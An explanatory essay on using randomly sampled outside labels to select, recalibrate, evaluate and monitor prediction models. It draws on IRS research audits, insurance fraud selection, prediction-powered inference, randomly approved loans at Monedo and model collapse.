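The random sample also revealed a mismatch between who understated their tax and whom the IRS audited, which the ordinary audit records alone could not have shown. The top tenth of earners were the most likely to understate their tax by more than $200, and the average amount was also highest among them. In 2014, however, the IRS audited the lowest earners at a higher rate than any other income group up to $1 million, except those near the top of that range. Many audits of the lowest earners were cheap checks by post before the IRS paid a refund.

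Random labels also let researchers test selection rules that the IRS has never used, because every return in the sample has an audit result. Black and colleagues found that models recovered more money when trained to predict how much tax a return understated, rather than whether it understated any. Training models this way also shifted audits towards people with high incomes.

However, random audits burden many people who have done nothing wrong. In Henderson and colleagues' data, 53% of randomly selected audits changed the tax owed by less than $200. The researchers asked whether the IRS could merge its two programmes so that each audit would both recover money and help estimate the average amount of tax people understate.

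### Adaptive Bin Sampling

Their method, Adaptive Bin Sampling, turns the model's predictions into a lottery in which suspicious returns hold more tickets. It works as follows:

1. A model trained on past audits predicts how much extra tax an audit of each return would find. The IRS may audit a few of the top returns with certainty.
2. A formula converts each prediction *r* into a score, such as exp(α*r*), where α controls how strongly the lottery favours high predictions.
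3. The method sorts returns with similar scores into groups, or bins. Each bin must hold at least as many returns as there are audits left to assign, so that none can run out.
4. Each bin gets a share of the draws proportional to its average score. The method draws a bin, picks a return from it uniformly at random, and repeats until it has used up the budget.
5. When the audits are finished, inverse-probability weighting gives the estimate for the whole population.

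If *r* is in thousands of dollars and α is 0.1, a return with a predicted adjustment of $3,000 scores 1.2 times as high as one predicted at $1,000. If α is 1, it scores 7.4 times as high. A low α therefore gives a nearly uniform sample, while a high α recovers more money but makes the estimate noisier.

Suppose that 10,000 returns fall into bins of 6,000, 3,000 and 1,000, with average scores of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and that the IRS can make 600 audits. On average it will audit 60 returns from the first bin, 180 from the second and 360 from the third. A return's chance of being audited is therefore 1%, 6% or 36%, depending on its bin, and each audited return gets a weight of 100, 16.7 or 2.8. Henderson and colleagues also allow a minimum audit chance for every bin, which limits the largest weights.

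They tested the method on research audits from 2006 to 2014, treating each year's sample as the whole population. Each method could select up to 600 returns a year from a pool of more than 10,000, and it received the results a year late, as the IRS often does. All methods began with two years of entirely random audits. The researchers repeated the test 20 times, each time making a different 80% of the returns available. In the table, bias is the average error across these repetitions, as a percentage of the true average adjustment, and spread is the standard deviation of that error.

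| Selection | Revenue | Audits changing tax by under $200 | Bias | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | $12.7M | 53.1% | 1.5% | 14.7 |
| Greedy: highest predictions only | $43.6M | 36.5% | 16.4% | 8.8 |
| Optimistic: high or uncertain predictions | $42.4M | 38.6% | 15.3% | 9.4 |
| Greedy with a 10% random share, model's estimate | $41.3M | 38.3% | 6.1% | 7.5 |
| The same audits, estimate from the random share | $41.3M | 38.3% | 4.3% | 37.4 |
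| Adaptive Bin Sampling, for revenue | $41.5M | 37.6% | 0.4% | 31.0 |
| Adaptive Bin Sampling, for precision | $40.5M | 38.3% | 0.6% | 24.5 |

Adaptive Bin Sampling recovered more than three times as much revenue as random selection. Over 5,400 audits, it also spared about 840 people an audit that would have found little or nothing. Giving up $1 million of revenue cut the spread from 31.0 to 24.5. The random-share and fully random estimates are also unbiased in theory, and their small errors in the table are due to chance.

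Adaptive Bin Sampling had a bias of 0.4% because its errors averaged out across the repetitions, but a typical estimate was off by about 31%. Combining bias and spread gives a typical error of 19% for greedy selection and 10% for greedy selection with a random share and the model's estimate. The latter also had a lower typical error than the fully random sample.

Henderson and colleagues still consider estimates without a guarantee against bias unacceptable for many public purposes. They could measure the greedy method's bias only because they had audit results for every return in the pool. An agency that used greedy selection would see stable estimates from year to year and could not tell that they were wrong. But it can calculate the spread from its own sample and reduce it with more audits. If spread falls with the square root of the sample size, 2,400 audits a year would cut it from 31.0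 to about 15.5. A company that needs only a reasonable guess might sensibly prefer the model's estimate, as long as it keeps the random share to check that estimate against.

Henderson and colleagues suggest that future versions of their method could use a model to reduce the spread in its estimates. The model's estimates are steadier partly because they reuse information from earlier years, which Adaptive Bin Sampling does not do.

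### Why greedy selection did so well

Greedy selection earned the most money, $2.1 million (5%) more than Adaptive Bin Sampling, but the confidence intervals overlapped. An agency that cares only about revenue might still see no reason to use another method. The test shows that random audits are not always necessary for finding good cases, at least over nine years.

Several features of the test helped the greedy method. It started with 1,200 random audits, so it never had to learn from its own choices alone. It could also examine 5% or 6% of the pool each year. The IRS audited 0.5% of individual returns in 2016, according to Black and colleagues, and an agency that audits so small a share sees less variety. The pool came from a stratified random sample, and its composition changed from year to year. Because of its errors, the model also picked many returns much like those in a random sample,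 which gave it some accidental exploration. Henderson and colleagues warn that this exploration might not be enough with a larger population and budget.

The optimistic method tries to explore by favouring tax returns whose adjustments are hard to predict. It audited more people with incomes above $1 million than greedy selection did, but didn't recover more money. Those people's adjustments are hard to predict partly because they vary so much, and auditing more similar people doesn't remove that variation. The cases a model predicts with the least certainty also aren't a representative sample, so an operator who labels them to improve the model still needs a random sample to measure its performance.

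### Strategies that learn the truth in the long run

Insurers usually investigate the claims with the highest predicted probability of fraud. Even if this greedy selection works for several years, the model might never learn what fraud looks like. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (Revelas, Boldea and Werker, 2025) studies this problem and calls a strategy consistent if the model's estimates converge to the true values as investigations accumulate.

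In one simulation, each claim had two features with values between 0 and 1, which might represent how recently the customer bought the policy and how much paperwork is missing. A logistic regression turned the weighted sum of the features into a probability of fraud. The true weights were both 1, but the insurer initially believed they were 2 and 1. It made 1,000 investigations in each of 50 runs and could investigate claims with any combination of feature values.

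The greedy insurer always investigated claims with both features at their maximum. It learned that about 88% of these claims were fraudulent, so it could infer that the two weights added up to 2. But weights of 1 and 1, 1.5 and 0.5, or 2 and 0 would all produce that figure. Given the insurer's starting beliefs, its estimates should settle at about 1.5 and 0.5. It would then put the fraud rate at 82% for claims with only the first feature and 62% for claims with only the second, when both rates are 73%. Investigating more claims of the same kind would not correct the error.

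Revelas and colleagues propose choosing claims at random in proportion to their predicted probability of fraud. Suppose an insurer can investigate one of ten claims, and its model gives one claim a 55% probability of fraud and the other nine 5% each. It would investigate the suspicious claim 55% of the time and each of the others 5% of the time. In the simulation, this gave the insurer enough variety to separate the effects of the two features, and its estimates converged to the true weights.

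They also show that an insurer using either strategy can retrain its model without weights if its formula for fraud is correct and it selects claims using only recorded information. Greedy selection failed in the simulation because the claims it selected were all alike, which weighting could not have fixed. The insurer would still need weights to estimate total fraud without relying on its formula.

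Thompson sampling, another popular strategy, did less well. It divides claims into groups, draws a plausible fraud rate for each from the evidence so far, and investigates the group with the highest draw. In a simulation with 50 groups, it quickly identified the groups with a lot of fraud, but its estimates for groups with little fraud remained poor because it seldom investigated them. The comparison favoured the proportional strategy, which was given the correct formula and had to estimate only one number, while Thompson sampling had to estimate 50 rates separately.

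The evidence for the proportional strategy comes only from simulations. Revelas and colleagues conjecture that a strategy is consistent if the chosen claims vary enough that the average of *xᵢxᵢ*′ converges to a fixed, invertible matrix, where *xᵢ* is the vector of claim *i*'s features. They haven't proved this or shown that their own strategy meets the condition. To test the strategy on real claims, they would need a set that an insurer had picked at random to investigate.

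This condition may help explain why greedy selection did much better on tax returns. The returns with the highest predictions differed from one another and changed each year, whereas the simulated insurer looked at identical claims. An operator can check for this by comparing the features of recently investigated cases with those of all cases. If the investigated cases cover a shrinking part of the range, the operator is losing the evidence needed to correct the model. Proportional selection would help, but it also needs a minimum probability, because if the model wrongly scores some type of fraud near zero, the operator would almost never investigate it.

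### The smaller research sample

The IRS has since cut its research audits sharply and begun to use AI to choose them. *Tax Gap* (2024), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal agencies for Congress, describes the changes. The first sample, for the 2001 tax year, had about 45,000 returns. The annual samples had between 12,500 and 14,200 returns from 2006 to 2015, and 3,400 in 2016. The IRS attributed the reduction to declining resources and expected the samples to stay at about 4,000 returns.

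For the 2019 tax year, the IRS selected 4,000 returns in the traditional way and another 4,000 with AI models that predict the risk of an error and the amount of tax at stake. To choose the first 1,500 of the AI-selected returns, it grouped taxpayers partly by how much an audit might reveal about new or recently unseen kinds of error, then picked at random within each group, so every return had a chance of being selected. It chose the other 2,500 from the remaining returns, focusing on taxpayers likely to owe a lot more tax.

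The 1,500 returns meet the selection test for outside labels even though a model helped to choose them, because returns are still picked at random within each group. The IRS can also use the other 2,500 in its estimates if it knows each return's overall chance of selection. If it has to rely on the 1,500 alone, its standard errors will be about three times as large as with 14,000 audits, unless the new grouping is more efficient than the old one. Some groups have shrunk by a larger proportion than the sample as a whole. The old sample included more than 2,500 people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low-paid workers, while the new one has included fewer than 500 a year.

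To fill the gaps, the IRS is exploring ways to add data from ordinary audits to its estimates. This could bring back the selection problem that the research programme was set up to avoid. Each ordinary audit would need a weight based on the return's chance of selection, which is hard to establish when automatic rules, tips and staff judgment all affect the choice. Auditors also check fewer lines of each return in ordinary audits, so a line with no reported error may not have been checked.

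The IRS dropped the traditional sample after 2019 before evaluating its replacement. It planned to compare the methods on how often audits find nothing and how much tax they recover. Those measures suit enforcement but are poor for judging a research sample. In Henderson and colleagues' test, greedy selection did best on both but had the largest bias.

GAO also found in 2024 that the documentation was too incomplete for an analyst to rerun the models. An agency that can't reconstruct how it selected a return may not know the return's sampling probability, which it needs for weighting. GAO reported that by August 2025 the IRS had completed most of the documentation but had paused work on a process for validating the models because of competing priorities.

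### Staff losses and missing estimates

In 2025 the IRS lost many of the people who produce and use these labels. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the IRS research division lost 63 employees who worked on AI at least part of the time, about 10% of its staff. Officials told GAO that fewer enforcement staff would mean fewer audits and so less data on audit results. The IRS might then be unable to train new models reliably or retrain old ones when a change in tax law alters how people behave. One official said the agency might stop using a model that ranks returns for audit because nobody would be available to audit them.

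The cuts to enforcement were larger. By January 2026, the IRS had 17,517 employees in auditing and collection, almost 10,000 fewer than in 2024, according to CBS News' *IRS audit revenue plunged following mass layoffs, Treasury watchdog finds*. Audit revenue fell by 35% in the 2025 fiscal year, from $10 billion to $6.5 billion, though some of that may recover as long audits finish. The IRS also opened 26% fewer audits of people with incomes above $400,000.

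The effect on a model trained on research audits depends mostly on how many of the lost audits were random. An agency under pressure to raise revenue has a reason to cut random audits first, since they recover less money. The damage would take time to appear because the risk score would keep working on familiar kinds of evasion, while the agency would have less and less evidence about new ones.

The main public use of the research audits is to estimate the tax gap, the difference between the tax people owe and what they pay on time. The latest official figure is $696 billion for 2022. The next was due in autumn 2025, but the Trump administration delayed it, according to a New York Times report discussed in *IRS delays release of latest Tax Gap amount* (Bell, 2026). It had still not appeared by 17 November 2026, when *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Update Leaves $606 Billion Estimate as Latest* (EconoTimes,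 2026) reported that $606 billion of the 2022 gap remained after late payments and enforcement.

Recent estimates also depend on old labels. For 2020 and 2021, the IRS generally assumed that people complied at the same rates as in 2014 to 2016 and applied those rates to newer totals. Such a projection can reflect economic growth but not a change in how honestly people report their income.

### What random audits miss

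Random selection also can't correct for what auditors fail to find. The research audits for 2014 to 2016 implied that individuals had underreported their tax by $145 billion a year. The IRS raised the estimate to $278 billion to allow for underreporting that its examiners had missed. For sole proprietors, whose income is often hard to verify, the adjustment raised the estimate from $34 billion to $80 billion.

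The method behind this adjustment, called detection controlled estimation, compares examiners who audit similar returns. Some find more than others, so the IRS estimates what a hypothetical best examiner would have found in every audit. The estimate will be too low if there are tricks that no examiner detects, and too high if the examiners who find the most are sometimes mistaken. IRS officials told GAO that they don't know which error is larger, and the IRS does not publish margins of error for the tax gap. The method generally needs each examiner to audit at least 15 returns with the same type of income, which is harder to arrange with a sample of 4,000. The IRS was developing a new method for a report due in summer 2026.

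A risk score trained on these audits will predict what examiners find, which can differ from what people owe. Suppose builders and investors each hide $10,000 of tax, and examiners find on average 80% of what builders hide but only 30% of what investors hide. The labels will average $8,000 for builders and $3,000 for investors, so using the model will lead to more audits of builders. Black and colleagues note that research audits are known to understate evasion by people with high incomes, so their own comparison across income groups probably understates the gap at the top.

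The IRS can't easily measure how much its examiners miss, because it can't audit the same taxpayer twice. Instead, it has asked two teams, specialists in wealthy taxpayers and the examiners who carry out research audits, to review the same returns from people with incomes above $30 million and say what they would look into. The two teams generally picked out different issues. Comparing the usual examiners only with one another won't reveal an issue they all overlook.

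A marketplace or an insurer is freer to check a case twice. Suppose two investigators independently review the same random sample, and one finds 40 frauds and the other 30, with 24 in common. The first investigator found 24 of the second's 30, or 80%. If the first investigator also found 80% of all the frauds in the sample, there are about 50, including four that neither investigator found. This calculation assumes that all frauds are equally easy to find. If both investigators tend to miss the same well-hidden frauds, the true number is higher, and the organisation needs a different kind of evidence, such as bank records, to find the rest.

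## Retraining, recalibrating and evaluating with outside labels

Even a large programme of random audits yields few labels compared with the records that accumulate automatically. A marketplace might collect 2,000 outside labels a month alongside chargeback records for hundreds of thousands of payments. It can use the outside labels in three ways. Retraining adds them to the next model's training data. Recalibration uses them to correct the current model's probabilities without changing the rest of the model. Evaluation uses them to measure how well the model works or how common fraud is.

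### Dividing the labels

A label used to build a model can't fairly test it. A flexible model can memorise the 600 audits it trained on, get all of them right and still miss a quarter of new frauds. Recalibration has a milder version of this problem. If the marketplace adjusts its scores to match 400 audits, the scores will match those audits whatever the true fraud rate is.

It is safest to assign each label to one use at random when drawing the sample, before anyone knows the result. Cases from the same person or merchant should stay together, because a model fitted to one of them has an advantage in predicting the others. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) split 33,126 skin images this way, keeping all the images from each of the 2,056 patients together.

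Recalibration needs the fewest labels because it may estimate only one or two numbers. Retraining needs the most, since 1,000 new labels hardly change a model that also learns from 500,000 old ones. Inverse-probability weighting gives the new labels more influence, but it magnifies the effect of chance on a small sample. With 2,000 labels a month, the marketplace might keep 1,000 for evaluation, 400 for recalibration and 600 for retraining. It should fill the evaluation share first, because otherwise it can't tell whether the other two uses helped.

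Labels used to test one model can help train the next, as long as the next model is tested on new labels. For example, the marketplace can add the labels it used to test its March model to the training data for April. If labels are too scarce to split, it can use cross-fitting. It divides the labels into five parts, trains five versions of the model on four parts each, and tests each version on the part left out. This uses every label for both training and testing, but it tests five slightly weaker models instead of the final one.

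When many models are compared on the same test labels, the winner's score also tends to overstate its accuracy. Suppose 20 models are all 80% accurate, and the marketplace tests them on 1,000 labels. The standard error of each result is 1.3 percentage points. If the errors are independent, the best result will be about 2.4 points too high on average. The marketplace should therefore test the winner again on labels that were not used to choose it.

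### Recalibrating from audits

Suppose the marketplace audits 400 randomly chosen payments that its model scored at about 20%, and investigators find 120 frauds. The estimated fraud rate is 30%, with a standard error of √(0.3 × 0.7 / 400), or 2.3 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 25.5% to 34.5%. This excludes 20%, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap, and the marketplace should treat a score of 20% as a 30% probability of fraud.

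Repeating this for ten bands of scores would take 4,000 audits. With fewer, the marketplace has to assume that the model's errors follow a simple pattern, for example that its odds of fraud are off by the same factor at every score. A probability of 20% means odds of 1 to 4, and 30% means odds of 3 to 7, which are about 1.7 times as high. Multiplying all the odds by 1.7 turns a score of 5% into 8% and a score of 50% into 63%. Platt scaling, a common method, also estimates a second number, which corrects scores that are too extreme or not extreme enough. Both methods extrapolate to scores with few audits, so the marketplace should spread its audits over the whole range, including the blocked payments.

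These corrections normally leave the cases in the same order, so AUC stays the same, but decisions may change. If the marketplace still wants to block every payment with a fraud probability above 50%, it now has to block those with an old score above 37%. Blocking more payments leads to fewer chargebacks, so the marketplace will depend more on random releases for labels.

An average can also hide different errors in different groups. The 400 audits might consist of 200 payments from established accounts, with 40 frauds, and 200 from new accounts, with 80. The model's 20% was right for established accounts but half the true rate for new ones. Raising every score to 30% would make the scores too high for established accounts and leave them too low for new ones. The standard errors of the two fraud rates are about 2.8 and 3.5 points, so 400 audits are enough to detect the difference. The marketplace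 needs a separate correction for each group, or a retrained model that uses account age.

Recalibrating on ordinary records could make calibration worse. If those records count every blocked payment as fraud, blocked payments scored at 60% will appear to need a much higher score, even if 60% is correct.

### Prediction-powered inference

Evaluation often means estimating a single number, such as the share of payments that are fraudulent or the share of answers that are wrong. An organisation could estimate it from the outside labels alone, but prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, also uses the model's predictions for every case. It averages the predictions over all cases, then adds the average error (label minus prediction) on the random sample.

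Suppose a company's software sorts 100,000 complaints by topic and puts 40% of them under billing. Staff label 500 random complaints without seeing the software's choices. In this sample, the software puts 210 under billing, of which 35 don't belong there, and misses 10 that do. The average correction is (10 − 35)/500, or −5 percentage points, so the estimated billing share is 40% − 5%, or 35%.

The labels alone would give 185 out of 500, or 37%. The estimates differ because, by chance, the sample contains a few too many complaints that the software puts under billing, 42% instead of 40%. The method uses the predictions to detect and correct for this.

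For *N* predictions and *n* labels, the estimate has a variance of

σ_f² / *N* + σ_ε² / *n*,

where σ_f² is the variance of the predictions and σ_ε² is the variance of the errors. With labels alone, the variance is σ_Y² / *n*, where σ_Y² is the variance of the labels themselves. When *N* is very large, the method therefore helps if the errors vary less than the labels do, a comparison that *Prediction-Augmented Trees for Reliable Statistical Inference* (2025) also sets out. In the complaints example, the standard error is 1.3 points with the predictions and 2.2 points without. The company would need about 1,300 labels to get the same precision from labels alone.

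Bad predictions can make the basic method less precise than the labels alone. A later version, PPI++, prevents this in large samples by multiplying the predictions by a number λ, which the analyst can estimate from the data. If λ is 0, the method uses only the labels, and if λ is 1, it is the original method. The best value in the complaints example is about 0.8, which reduces the standard error slightly, to 1.25 points. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) points out that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, even when the predictions are biased.

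Anyone using published code should check what λ multiplies. In *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025), λ multiplies the correction instead of the predictions, so a value of 0 means using the predictions with no correction.

### When predictions save labels

Chen, Guo and Li derive a rule of thumb for planning. When predictions far outnumber labels, using the predictions reduces the number of labels needed by a fraction of about *R*², the squared correlation between prediction and truth. They tested their formulas on three medical datasets. The table gives the number of labels needed for an 80% chance of detecting a chosen difference.

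| Quantity to estimate | Squared correlation | Cases with predictions only | Labels needed alone | Labels needed with predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance of two types of pancreas cell, good model | 0.98 | 500 | 785 | 306 |
| The same, weak model | 0.14 | 500 | 785 | 740 |
| Average blood pressure | 0.26 | 2,000 | 187 | 142 |
| Share of skin images with melanoma | Below 0.05 | 10,000 | 1,334 | 1,296 |

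The plans worked when the researchers tested them on repeated samples of held-out data, with success rates above 80%. The good cell model saved 61% of the labels rather than 98%, because 500 extra cells were too few to estimate the average prediction precisely. With 2,000 extra cells, the formula would give a requirement of only 20 to 30 labels, but Chen and colleagues found their approximation least reliable with about that many labels.

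The melanoma model saved hardly any labels despite its AUC of 0.83. Only 1.8% of the images showed melanoma, so false alarms far outnumbered correct detections. At that rate, a classifier that catches 75% of melanomas and wrongly flags 25% of the other images would have a squared correlation of only 0.02. If half of the images showed melanoma, its squared correlation would be 0.25.

Prediction-powered inference can still help when outcomes are rare. In the earlier example of a marketplace with 1,000,000 payments, 60% of flagged payments and 0.2% of unflagged ones were fraudulent. The squared correlation between flag and fraud is about 0.45, because the flags are usually right. With 1,000 uniformly random audits, tuned prediction-powered inference would cut the standard error for total fraud from about 2,810 to 2,090. However, auditing 100 flagged and 900 unflagged payments would cut it to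 1,550 without any further use of predictions. An organisation that can choose which cases to label should therefore improve its sample before trying a more sophisticated estimator.

### Conditions for a valid estimate

In *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026) give three conditions for using the basic method. The labelled cases must be a random sample of the whole population, the model must not have been trained on them, and the model's inputs must be available for every case. When these conditions hold, a poor model only makes the estimates less precise.

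If the complaints software had trained on all 500 labelled cases and memorised them, its errors on them would be zero, and so would the correction. The company would report 40% with a tiny standard error, although the software's estimate is 5 points too high. Song and colleagues call this reuse of labels "double-dipping" and found that it made confidence intervals too narrow in an analysis of house prices.

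No version of the method can remove the bias from non-random labels if the reason a label is missing depends on what the label would have been. Chargebacks can't supply the correction, because blocked payments never produce them. If the organisation sampled cases with unequal but known probabilities, it can weight each case's error by the inverse of that case's selection probability.

Some recent papers extend this method. *Beyond Point Predictions* (2026) tries to get more from each prediction by using the whole range of possible outcomes that a model predicts, and uses the labelled sample to estimate how that range relates to the truth. *Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) extends the method to several predictors and to designs in which some cases are labelled more often than others. *Prediction-Powered Conditional Inference* (2026) estimates outcomes for a particular kind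 of case, such as payments of a given size, instead of the overall average. These estimates vary more because few labelled cases will closely resemble any one case.

### Monitoring errors over time

The same correction can help track a model's error rate over time. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, use it in a monitor that limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however long it runs. In each period, a second model supplies provisional labels for most cases, and the monitor uses a few true labels to correct for that model's average error. The monitor then calculates a lower bound on the deployed model's average error since launch and raises an alarm when that bound exceeds an upper bound on the original error plus a margin the operator chooses.

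The second model can be a large language model or even the deployed model itself. The guarantee does not depend on the second model's accuracy, but the speed of detection does. A deployed classifier that marked its own answers only as right or wrong would always mark them right, so its provisional labels would add no information to the true labels.

Averaging since launch also makes the monitor slow to detect a late change. If a model's error rate is 5% for 50 weeks and 15% from then on, the average takes 13 weeks after the change to pass 7%, even when every error is known. The operator could restart the monitor now and then, but each restart adds another risk of a false alarm.

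### Randomly approved loans at Monedo

Lenders have long tried to manage without outside labels by using reject inference, which means using data on accepted applicants to guess how rejected ones would have repaid. Lenders can't easily check whether the guesses help, because they don't know how the rejected applicants would have repaid. Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024) could check in *Fighting Sampling Bias* because the online lender Monedo had approved 1,967 small loans in Spain at random. They also had data on 39,579 loans approved in the usual way and 18,047 rejected applications.

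Of the ordinary loans, 39% went bad, meaning that the borrower fell at least three months behind, compared with 66% of the random loans (with a standard error of about 1 point). Monedo had historically approved 20% to 40% of applicants. If the 39% rate applied to those approvals, about 73% to 84% of rejected applicants would have been bad risks. The lender was right to be wary of rejected applicants, but labelling them all as bad would have been wrong for roughly one in five.

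In an initial simulation, a lender repeatedly retrained its model on accepted customers. When the model was tested on past accepted customers, the bad rate among the loans it would approve appeared to be 1.4%. On a representative sample of applicants, it was about 21%.

Testing a lending model on accepted customers makes its task look easier than it is. If only 30 of 100 applicants would repay, a lender that approves 40 must accept at least 10 bad risks, or 25% of those it approves, however good its model is. But if the lender tests the model on past customers, nearly all of whom repaid, the model can pick the best 40% without including any bad risks.

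The study then tried two remedies. The first was a form of reject inference called bias-aware self-learning, which works as follows:

1. It discards the rejected applicants who are least like accepted customers, because guesses about them are unreliable, and those who are most like them, because they add little.
2. A simple model trained on accepted customers scores a random selection of the remaining applicants. The method labels only those with the most extreme scores, and labels more of them bad than good.
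3. A stronger model trains on the accepted customers and the newly labelled applicants together. The process repeats until the estimated performance stops improving.

On the random loans, this raised the model's AUC from 0.798 to 0.817 and reduced the bad rate among the loans the model would approve from 23.9% to 22.1%. Most older methods had little effect or made the model worse. Labelling every rejected applicant as bad reduced the AUC to 0.668, and only four of the nine methods tested ranked above ignoring rejected applicants. In the simulation, where the researchers knew every applicant's outcome, self-learning recovered about a quarter of the performance lost through missing labels.

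The second remedy changed only the evaluation. The researchers gave each rejected applicant a random label, drawn using the probability from an existing score. They measured the model's performance on accepted and rejected applicants together, and averaged the results over many repeated draws. On Monedo's data, the typical error in the predicted AUC fell from 0.123 to 0.011. Weighting the accepted customers to resemble all applicants did not help, with an error of 0.128.

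Kozodoi and colleagues estimated that self-learning adds $2.97 of profit per loan and better evaluation adds $29.27. They assumed an average loan of $375, interest of about 17% and a loss of half the amount due when a loan goes bad. Under these assumptions, a lender breaks even when about 30% of its loans go bad. If it expects 25% to go bad and 35% do, it will plan for a profit of about $10 per loan but lose $12. With better evaluation, the lender would know to approve fewer applicants.

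The exact figure for evaluation is doubtful, because the study also puts the gain at no more than 5.67 cents per dollar lent, or about $21 on a $375 loan. The figure also applies only to a lender that can set its approval rate anywhere between 10% and 50%. Even so, $21 is about seven times the gain from self-learning.

Both remedies use a model to supply the missing answers, so neither produces outside labels. If the old score wrongly rates some group of applicants as very bad risks, the improved evaluation will repeat the mistake. In the simulations, the researchers deliberately corrupted the old scores and still got better estimates than by ignoring rejected applicants. But a lender can't tell how wrong its own scores are without lending to some of the people it would otherwise reject. The random loans showed that the guesses were good enough at Monedo, but they may not be good enough elsewhere.

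The random loans were also useful for choosing between models. Kozodoi, Katsas and colleagues (2019), in *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring*, trained a set of models with different settings and ranked them twice, once on accepted customers and once on a sample that included applicants the lender would normally reject. The rank correlation was 0.013, so a lender that picked the best model on accepted customers would have done about as well picking one at random. The models were all of one type, and the correlation might have been higher among more varied models.

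### What accepted cases can establish

A lender without random loans can still calculate a range for the default rate among all its applicants. If it approves 300 of 1,000 applicants and 117 of them default, the rate is between 11.7% (if everyone it rejected would have repaid) and 81.7% (if none would have). More records of the same kind won't narrow this range. With its sample of 1,967 random loans, Monedo could estimate its own rate to within a few percentage points.

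Such ranges are sometimes enough to act on. In *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) study algorithms that make decisions about two groups of people. They measure accuracy by the share of wrong decisions and fairness by how similar the groups' approval rates are. In some cases, they can prove that the current algorithm could be improved whatever the missing labels are, and construct another that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair.

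For an exact answer, they rely on inverse-probability weighting, which a strict threshold rules out but random releases allow.

### Retraining on accepted cases only

The uncertainty about rejected cases matters even more when a lender retrains repeatedly. The small example by Valdrighi and colleagues, in which the model ends up at the wrong end of its range, comes from an October 2026 proof that this can happen in a single round.

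In their example, 90% of applicants have a feature *x* equal to −1, the other 10% have *x* equal to 1, and every applicant would repay. The model has one adjustable number, θ, between 0 and some limit *B*. It gives each applicant the score θ*x*, which the logistic function turns into a probability of repayment. The lender accepts anyone with a score of at least zero, which corresponds to a probability of at least 50%.

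If the lender knew whether each applicant would repay, retraining would set θ to 0. Both types would then get a predicted probability of 50%, and the lender would accept everyone. A higher θ would improve the prediction for one applicant in ten and worsen it for the other nine.

But if θ starts even slightly above 0, the lender accepts only the applicants with *x* = 1. They all repay, so the highest available θ, *B*, fits the accepted cases best, and retraining moves θ there and keeps it there. If *B* is 5, the model gives accepted applicants a 99.3% chance of repaying and rejected ones 0.7%. Its log loss, a penalty for confident mistakes, is 0.007 on the accepted cases but 4.5 on all applicants. With θ at 0, the log loss on all applicants would have been 0.69.

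The example is deliberately extreme. The model lacks an intercept, a constant that would let it rate both types highly, so it can only favour one type at the expense of the other. The proof shows how bad the result can be but doesn't estimate how bad it usually is.

A few random approvals would fix this case. Of 10,000 applicants, the lender accepts the 1,000 with *x* = 1. If it also accepts one in 100 of the others at random, it will see about 90 of them repay. Counting each of these 90 as 100 applicants restores the correct proportions, and retraining returns θ to 0. Without this weighting, θ would settle at about 2.4 in the next round, and the lender would keep rejecting 90% of applicants, apart from the random approvals.

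### A worst-case remedy and its limits

For lenders that have no such labels, Valdrighi and colleagues propose a worst-case training method. The lender sets lower and upper limits on each rejected applicant's probability of repaying, then trains the model using the real labels of accepted applicants and, for each rejected applicant, a smooth approximation of the worst loss the limits allow.

Limits of 0% and 100% are always valid but of little use. To narrow them, the lender assumes that the probability of repayment can't change by more than a constant *L* for each unit of difference between two applicants. Suppose *L* is 0.15. If an accepted applicant has a 60% chance of repaying and differs from a rejected one by 2 units, the rejected applicant's chance is between 30% and 90%. If another accepted applicant has a 50% chance and differs from the same rejected applicant by 1 unit, the limits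 narrow to 35% and 65%. The lender keeps the tightest limits it can derive from its past customers.

The paper proves that the error added by one round of retraining is at most proportional to the share of applicants rejected times the average gap between those applicants' limits. If the lender keeps rejecting 60% of applicants but narrows the average gap from 100 points to 8, this bound becomes 12.5 times smaller. Over many rounds, the model stays within a fixed distance of the one that full labels would produce, provided that retraining with full labels would converge. The paper doesn't prove that the worst-case version converges.

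The method was tested on a simulated loan market based on American credit scores, with 100,000 applicants in each of 400 rounds. For rejected applicants, the gap between the limits fell to about 8 points, with average limits of 16% and 24%. The final model performed about as well as one trained with every label, and came closer to it than any of the other methods tested. A method that reused accepted cases from the previous three rounds performed almost the same as one that used only the latest round, because both were missing the same applicants.

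The method's weakness is that it depends on the constant *L*, which ordinary records can't reveal because two populations can look identical among accepted applicants and differ completely among rejected ones. The lender has to rely on an expert's judgment or collect outside labels after all. With 2,000 randomly accepted applicants, estimates of *L* averaged 0.287, when the true value was 0.15. Overestimating *L* keeps the guarantee but makes the limits wider than necessary. Using the 0.287 estimate increased the model's loss by only 0.001, although the model ended up further from the one trained with full labels. In the simulation, setting *L* too low brought the model closer to the fully labeled one, but the guarantee no longer holds in that case.

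The simulated applicants differed only in credit score and race, and distances between real applicants with hundreds of features would be much harder to interpret. The guarantees also don't account for the random error from having a finite number of customers. A lender with 2,000 random approvals could instead weight them and add them directly to its training data, but the paper doesn't test this.

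## Models that learn from text and judgments made by models

A lender's model only affects which repayments the lender observes, but a language model writes text that developers may later use as training data. They may do this by accident, when they scrape the internet, or on purpose, because generated text is cheap. Developers also use models to judge text, such as whether an answer is right or a comment is abusive. In both cases, one model's mistakes can enter the next model's training data as if they were facts.

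### How variety disappears

Model collapse is the loss of quality or variety in models trained repeatedly on model-generated data. Suppose a corpus has 1,000 sentences, each of a different kind, and a model learns their proportions perfectly, so it is equally likely to produce each kind. When it writes 1,000 new sentences, some kinds come up more than once, and about 370 don't come up at all. A second model trained only on the new sentences can't produce the missing kinds. About 160 kinds remain after ten rounds, and about 20 remain after 100 rounds.

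The model in this example makes no mistakes, so chance alone is enough to cause collapse. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) lists two further sources of error in real models. A model may be unable to represent the data exactly, and its training may not find the best fit.

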